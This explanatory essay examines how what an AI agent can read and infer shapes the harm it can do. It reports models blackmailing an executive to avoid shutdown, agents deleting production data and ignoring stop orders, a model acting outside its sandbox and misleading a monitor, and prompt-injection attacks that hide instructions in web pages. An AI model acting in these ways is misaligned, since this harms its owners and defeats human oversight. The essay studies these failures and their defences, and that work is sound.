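
In Anthropic's earlier incidents, an open connection made breaking out unnecessary. In these small cases, however, Claude sometimes did get around a restriction on a data source or on its own tool, and some of the cases came from internal use as well as evaluations. So a loosely enforced limit on what an agent can read may fail long before the agent has the skill to break out of a well-built sandbox.

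METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, and Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior.

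## What changes when an agent can read an organisation's mail, files and passwords?

Companies give office agents private information because an agent can't answer mail it can't read. That information can also give an agent a reason to do harm, something to threaten people with, or a password to a system its owner never meant it to use. In the best-known cases so far, an agent with such information needed only a few steps of reasoning to do damage.

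### A mailbox with a secret in it

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for to achieve its goal. They tested 16 models, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the blackmail scenario, the agent handled email at a fictional company, and its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that Kyle, who was in charge of the shutdown, was having an affair.

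Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. VentureBeat reports that leading models resorted to blackmail between 65% and 96% of the time when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over their goal. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints, and in the most extreme ones they took actions that could have led to someone's death.

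The model found both a motive and a means of pressure in the mailbox. It needed little reasoning to connect the two, but it also had to be willing to use them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical sample, only a few sentences long. The model reasons that it can't serve American interests once it is shut down, so it has to prevent the shutdown, and that using the affair is the most effective way. If this took five steps and an agent got each one right only 90% of the time, it would still complete all five 59% of the time.

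A real mailbox would make the reasoning harder. The evidence of an affair might be three ambiguous messages among 50,000, and when an answer depends on scattered details, models still miss many of them.

### Did the secret cause the blackmail?

Lynch and colleagues varied whether the agent faced a shutdown and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. When they removed both threats, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Evidence of the affair was presumably still in the mailbox, so knowing a compromising secret wasn't enough to make the models use it.

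The researchers don't appear to have varied access to information alone, because removing the shutdown changed the agent's situation as well as what it could read. A cleaner test would keep the shutdown but hide either the news of it or the affair from the agent. An agent that doesn't know about the affair can't threaten to reveal it, but it might try something else. In another sample from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with extra training considered raising concerns about the rushed timeline. It also considered preserving itself by technical means, but ruled that out because it had access only to email. It decided to comply with the shutdown.

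Some models rarely blackmailed anyone. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its smaller o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic adapted the scenario for these models, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those for other models. But such large gaps between models with access to similar mail suggest that a model's propensity to blackmail mattered a great deal.

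The models chose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, and that remains true even if the scenarios were contrived, as critics usually object. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself emphasised it had limited the models' choices. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The objection is right about frequency, because a 96% rate in a scenario built to tempt the model is almost no evidence of how often office agents will blackmail people.

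Kutasov and colleagues give the objection some further support. They think the models treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An agent reading ordinary mail, such as delivery notes, might not behave the same way.

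### Changing the model and leaving the mailbox alone

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and it didn't carry over well to agents. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime:

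| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the AI never faced a temptation itself, yet they worked as well as the larger set of temptations with about 1/28 of the text. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

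Anthropic's research summary *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. The agents could read the same things before and after training, so the improvement came because they were less inclined to blackmail.

A perfect score on this test is limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of zero is no guarantee of safety. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, yet it was among the models that took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated security test. Models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud in a mid-2026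 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

### The token that deleted a company's data

Claude Opus 4.6 was also the model behind a real accident at PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April 2026. The best first-hand account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, and by Crane's account it went wrong as follows:

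1. The agent was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do this it needed a *token*, a password for programs. It went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
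4. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent a single command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its recent backups.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from its own off-site backups.

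*PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be wrong. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but he isn't neutral, because the accident also depended on a token his own company had left in a readable file. Railway's logs could confirm which command the agent sent and what the token allowed, but not why the agent acted as it did.

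The PocketOS accident closely matches the earlier example of an agent that finds a password in an old email and wipes a database it can't read. The PocketOS agent didn't have to exploit a software flaw or deceive anyone. Better reasoning would probably have made it safer, because a more careful agent would have checked what was on the volume first.

The owner also didn't know how much the agent could do. According to The Verge, PocketOS hadn't realised that the token gave that kind of access. In general, an agent's access includes whatever the credentials it can read will open, and those systems may contain more credentials. If $A_0$ is the access an owner grants and $G(A)$ is the extra access that comes from credentials readable with access $A$, then

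$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup G(A_k)$$

The agent's real access is everything it can reach by using the credentials it finds to search for more, until it finds nothing new. Suppose the invoice agent can read a shared folder. A spreadsheet there lists the password for a file server, and a settings file on the server contains a token for the bank. After two rounds, the agent can make payments of any size, though its official permissions haven't changed. Each round takes only a search and a login, so a mediocre agent could do it, and at PocketOS one round was enough.

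### How reading lets an attacker in

A prompt injection lets an outsider, rather than the model, choose the harmful action. This works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison's explanation that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". A model can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

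*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent collects the private data and sends it out. If any one feature is missing, the theft fails. But a mailbox can supply all three, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

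Willison describes a demonstration attack by the security company PromptArmor on Google's programming tool Antigravity. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in text one pixel high. When Google's Gemini model read the page, it collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then had a browser subagent pass them to a malicious website. PromptArmor had planned the attack beforehand, so the model only had to follow the instructions. Blocking outgoing email wouldn't have helped, because the data left through the browser.

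A wider observation scope makes such attacks both likelier and more damaging. If each document has an independent probability $q$ of containing an injection that works, the chance of at least one success in $n$ documents is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If one email in 10,000 contains a successful attack, an agent that reads 500 emails has about a 5% chance of obeying one, and an agent that reads 5,000 has a 39% chance. Filters and training can lower the rate of successful attacks. Reading more also gives an attacker more to steal. While the chance of obeying an attack is small, doubling both the untrusted mail and the private data roughly quadruples the expected loss, assuming the loss is proportional to the data.

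Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. A fake-invoice attack needs untrusted content and a payment tool, but no private data has to leave the company. Removing one of the three features may therefore still leave an owner exposed to fraud or data deletion.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the process. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's findings. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but this couldn't undo what the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues.

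In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as an employer, interviewed him several times and gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft.

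Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, and the company disclosed the AI tool's role only four days later. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the new feature of the attack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other methods were familiar, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal considers the attack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

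Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his description fits Binance's timeline. The published accounts don't explain what the AI tool did, and they don't mention prompt injection. It is therefore unclear whether the problem was what the tool could read, which might have shown the attackers how to reach the developers' computers, or what it could do, such as run commands on them. The attackers might also have reached those computers without the tool, given how much they had managed by other means.

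### How much reasoning did the harm take?

The Binance theft took months of planning, but as far as anyone has reported, people did the planning. An attacker who can use a company's agent doesn't need it to reason deeply, because the attacker can supply the plan and use the agent for its access. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity worked much the same way. The blackmailing models and the PocketOS agent chose their own actions, but took only a few steps.

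These harms needed some skill. An agent must be able to search files and write a valid command before a stray token becomes dangerous, and the language models of a few years ago would often have failed at that. Above that fairly low threshold, access mattered more than further reasoning ability in the token and injection cases. In the blackmail tests, the agent's tendency to blackmail mattered at least as much as its access, since training nearly eliminated the behaviour while the agent could still read the same emails.

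No agent in these cases kept up a complicated deception for months, such as the fake-supplier fraud, which would take much deeper reasoning. The lack of examples is weak evidence that agents can't do it, because people notice a deleted database within minutes but may never notice a well-run fraud.

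## When does seeing too little make an agent more dangerous?

The PocketOS agent did harm with a token it didn't need to see, but agents can also do harm because they see too little. An agent may lose an instruction to wait, mistake a real company for part of an exercise, or carry out one part of a crime without seeing the others. In several experiments, restoring a short instruction prevented most of the harm without giving the agent any new access.

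### An order that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and calendars. In her account, which Willison reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. Within three minutes she had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it by hand. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

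The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she believes the summary left out her order. The agent still had its task and its delete command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the order existed only in the chat, whereas OpenClaw's memory file would have survived compaction. Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* reports that Yue called trusting the agent a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was too small to expose a failure that begins with compaction.

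Yue herself blamed compaction, but her explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but told another user she might have missed something. Losing her original order also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new ones, unless the software withheld them while the agent was working.

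Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message such as "continue" and deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary lost the order in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the order. When the researchers repeated the order straight after compaction, deletions occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30. Some may have remained because a summary could also change the task. One summary turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam.

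*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that the missing rule causes the harm. Chen gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule it could see, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used a DeepSeek model's summaries. Its reasoning ability was the same each time, so the difference came from what the summary contained.

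Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. After compaction, the invoice agent would probably still treat theft as wrong, but it might lose the rule that new suppliers need a phone call.

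### Why summaries lose rules

An agent can still finish its job when it works from a summary that omits a rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on long programming and research tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent. But on ProgramBench, where the prompt included three rules against cheating, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The summaries omitted these rules even though the model was asked to include constraints that should persist.

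Salle and colleagues think this happens because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, while the rules exist only in the context. Each summary also builds on the one before, so a dropped rule rarely returns. The models differed a lot, with Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. But a lost rule can't have been the original cause of the cheating in ProgramBench runs, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

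Summaries can also contain permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied two small open models and found false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries. In one example, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded only a conditional approval. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler and reran such cases, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The fall was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11. Chu hadn't planned the larger comparison in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but one such sentence could be enough to make the invoice agent release a payment.

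### Told that there was no internet

In the 2026 testing incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. To find out how much this mistake mattered, Anthropic used *resampling*, in which researchers return to a chosen point in the record of a run, edit what the model has just read, and let it continue from there many times.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tried adding different clues:

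| What Anthropic added | Any action against the company's system | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already treated it as real. The model lacked information about whether it had permission. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row, so the true rate behind the observed zero could be a few per cent.

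Missing information explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing a malicious package. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. It gave up its planned route only when it was told outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. If a model proceeds after acknowledging that its target may be real, the problem is its propensity to act despite that risk, which more evidence may not fix.

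The internal research model's behaviour depended partly on whether it had an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic added an instruction saying the model could end a broken task without penalty, it always stopped within four turns of losing its original target. In the real run, it didn't have that option and looked for other targets.

A rule also has to stay prominent. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came afterwards, and never without the reminder. The reminder was still in the context window after three turns, so a rule can become much less effective long before compaction removes it.

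### Pieces of a hidden plan

An outsider can also narrow an agent's view on purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. The operators' software divided the attack into small technical tasks for separate subagents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the subagents couldn't see the malicious purpose. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

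In an office, one agent might add a supplier, another might match its invoice to an order, and a third might pay it. All three requests would look ordinary, even if the same fraudster had sent them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic reports no experiment in which the model saw the whole plan, so we don't know how much splitting up the work mattered. The false story may have mattered as much, especially for tasks like sorting stolen data by its intelligence value, which would be hard to present as routine. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity, which no single task would have revealed.

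### When the earlier context misled the model

Mythos 5 judged its situation less accurately with the full record of the incident than fresh copies of the model did with fragments of it, so missing context was not the whole problem. Anthropic showed the copies each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read them that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% in context.

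The comparison is slightly unfair because the fresh copies were answering a direct question, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package.

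The extra context included a false statement from Anthropic and hundreds of steps in which the model had acted on it. The model interpreted evidence against the simulation theory as evidence of how elaborate the simulation was. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm jumped back to about 40%, perhaps because the summary left out some of that reasoning. But the share had fallen after the first compaction, so removing context doesn't reliably fix the problem.

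The same reasoning also misled a monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and results. Removing the reasoning helped because it was a mistaken argument, whereas the text missing in Mittal's experiments was a record of the agent's own work.

### Means and guidance

These cases suggest distinguishing between two kinds of information. *Enabling information* gives an agent the means to do something, such as a password, an account number or a server address. *Guiding information* covers what is permitted, what is real and what the agent's work is for. Enabling information makes an agent more likely to gain access and to succeed in a harmful attempt, while guiding information makes a well-disposed agent less likely to make the attempt. Counting everything an agent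 can read as context breadth therefore combines information that can raise the risk with information that can lower it.

An owner can often give an agent rules without giving it new means of doing harm. A rule such as "Wait for my approval before deleting" doesn't give the agent access to another account or reveal a password. In Chen's tests, adding the rule back after every compaction took about 47 tokens and cut violations to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing orders, which the software attached to each summary. The share of orders that survived rose from 1–12%, depending on the kind of session, to 90–95%. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow the orders, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

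Some rules that guide an agent can also help it do harm. Telling the invoice agent that payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval shows it when to ask, but also how large a fraudulent payment it could make without anyone checking. If the owner removed the rule, an honest agent might not ask for approval. A better solution is for the owner to have the payment software enforce the limit and tell the agent only that some payments will need approval.

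Facts about what is real are harder to separate, because the response that shows a website is live also shows that the agent can reach it. An owner can say that a machine is online, but only if the owner knows, and in Anthropic's incidents the people running the tests were wrong about this. Such facts could also help an agent with bad intentions. Anthropic warns that future models may behave better only when they recognise that they are being evaluated, and knowing which systems are real would help an agent do this.

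A task's purpose may be the hardest information to give an agent, because whoever assigns the task can lie about it. The espionage group gave a respectable purpose instead of its real one. A fraudster could likewise tell the invoice agent that a new supplier is urgent and already approved. To check that story, the agent would have to read more of the company's mail and records, which may contain passwords and bank details its owner wanted to keep from it.

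## Can a strong reasoner work out what it is not shown?

Hiding a document from an agent protects its contents only if the agent can't work them out from everything else it reads. How likely the agent is to do so depends on the kind of fact. In recent experiments, models identified who wrote anonymous texts from slight clues. Better reasoning improved the results from the same clues, though in one experiment extra clues helped much more. In cryptography, models have found weaknesses without seeing any system that an attacker would want to break into.

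### A city with its name removed

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues, tested whether a model could learn a fact that its training data never stated. They renamed Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on its distances and directions from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance usually settles which one is right. The city could therefore be identified by combining several training examples, but not from any single one.

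Treutlein and colleagues used only cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city and added noise to the distances. After about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could often identify the city, its country and what people ate there. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. But the researchers call the ability unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in another task.

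An office agent would find such clues in its context window, not in its training data. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. But they didn't let it reason step by step, which current agents do.

Later work has both extended and limited the result. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a study in which models trained only to make risky choices could sometimes report that they took risks. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on four games and found that writing out their reasoning sometimes made them perform worse, because they followed irrelevant or misleading lines of thought. So a model that reasons for longer won't necessarily infer more.

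### Naming anonymous authors

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how far reasoning can replace observation. They removed names and links, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of the forum Hacker News. *Precision* is the share of a method's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of people it correctly finds. A method that guesses only when it is nearly certain has high precision but usually lower recall.

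| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% | Recall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for the most similar profile | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then low-effort reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

In the last two rows, one model chose among the 100 most similar profiles and GPT-5.2 checked its choice. Every method worked from the same accounts, so the gains came from using that evidence better. High reasoning effort made no real difference at 90% precision but added nine percentage points at 99%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly with telling matches that were certain from those that were only probable.

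These people were easier to find than most anonymous users, since they had once linked the two accounts themselves. Each of them also had a match in the pool, which a real investigator couldn't assume.

A second experiment varied the amount of evidence as well as the reasoning effort. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, high-effort reasoning raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5%, a factor of 1.6. With high effort throughout, recall was 3.1% for users whose two halves had one film in common and 48.1% for users with ten or more, a factor of about 15. These ratios would change with a weaker model or a narrower range of films, but the gap between them is large.

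One shared film does little to identify a user. Picking out one user among 9,781 takes $\log_2 9{,}781 \approx 13.3$ bits of information. If one user in 50 mentions a certain film, a match on that film supplies $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, which leaves about 196 candidates. Three such films would supply 16.9 bits, more than enough if people chose their films independently. With only one film, a model has to find the missing bits in the ratings or the wording, and it can only guess if they aren't there.

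Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would notice the same signals that models do, so models mostly make identification cheaper. In a separate test, their agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, for $1 to $4 per profile.

Newer models can do some of this without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text with no tools, web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews, never made public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

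Accuracy depended on both reasoning effort and how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data. A model that names a reviewer is partly recalling its training data, so a newer model may do better because it was trained on more text, not because it reasons better. The same difficulty applies to the journalist Kelsey Piper's report, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 unpublished words, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) adds that Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

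Tests on photographs have a similar problem. *Not Where You Think* (2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor pictures and screened out recognisable landmarks, so that a model would have to reason from the scenery. But *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that clues to who took a picture, which it calls "photographer leakage", can reverse the ranking of models. A model's score on such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how well it reasons about places.

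In an office, an anonymous complaint about the finance department could identify its author to an agent that has read the staff's emails.

### Recognising a test

An owner may also want to hide from an agent that it is being tested, because an agent that knows may behave better than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell the difference, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people did better on records of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

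Those models are more than a year old, and researchers had asked them whether they were being tested, so the figures don't show how often a model suspects a test unprompted. Still, a test contains many small details, and an owner who removes the obvious ones may leave enough others for a model to recognize it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they meet later, so what a model has read about testing can help too.

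Models also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it took a real network for a simulation. Keeping an agent ignorant of its situation is therefore unreliable. A capable agent may work out the truth, which makes its good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that it is safe, or it may reach a false conclusion and do real damage because of it.

### Discoveries that need no target

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, a system can hide a secret by publishing a point slightly off the grid, because finding the nearest grid point is very hard without the private key. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose repeating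 algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives its running time as roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

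Here $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is a polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$, this growth is *quasi-polynomial*, which is far slower than exponential. Doubling $n$ from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies $2^n$ by about $10^{301}$, but $n^{\log_2 n}$ by only two million.

The algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because its advantage appears only at sizes much larger than anyone uses. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. The advantage also comes from increasing $n$, whereas both standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by raising $k$. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

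Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. CIRG does expect the attack to improve, though it is unclear whether the improvements will ever matter at the sizes in use. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident than before in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

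The lattice algorithm concerns mathematical objects that anyone can write down, so seeing a company's network wouldn't have helped to find it. The published accounts don't list what the model had to work with, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) does so for an earlier discovery, an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked together in a sandbox with published cryptography papers, Python and the mathematics program Sage. A researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices gave occasional guidance. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the copies found a hidden symmetry that cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million.

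The model did need to read earlier research, which had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. All of that research was public and none of it concerned a victim, so blocking access to real systems would have made no difference.

In a related project, Mythos Preview at first refused to look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. After a few messages urging it to try for something new, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best known, so neither information nor ability had been the initial obstacle.

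The clearest danger emerged a few days after the lattice papers, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, but they are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new US standards. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027.

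The danger of a system like this lies in its output. A sandbox can stop an agent from attacking a bank itself, but the agent's answers have to leave the sandbox to be useful, and a few pages describing a flaw could be enough for someone else to carry out the attack.

### What reasoning can't supply

Even a mathematical attack usually needs some data from its target. To recover a cipher's secret key, an attacker typically collects messages along with their encrypted forms. For a weakened version of the cipher LEA, with 13 of its 24 rounds, the best published attack needed about $2^{98}$ pairs of messages, which nobody could collect. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reduced this to fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, about a billion, and that the attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, so better reasoning replaced nearly all of the data the earlier attack needed.

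Strong reasoning can't completely replace observation. A random key, like a random password, gives an attacker nothing to reason from until they see something encrypted with it. But the minimum they need to see is tiny, because one or two short messages with their encrypted forms contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key in principle.

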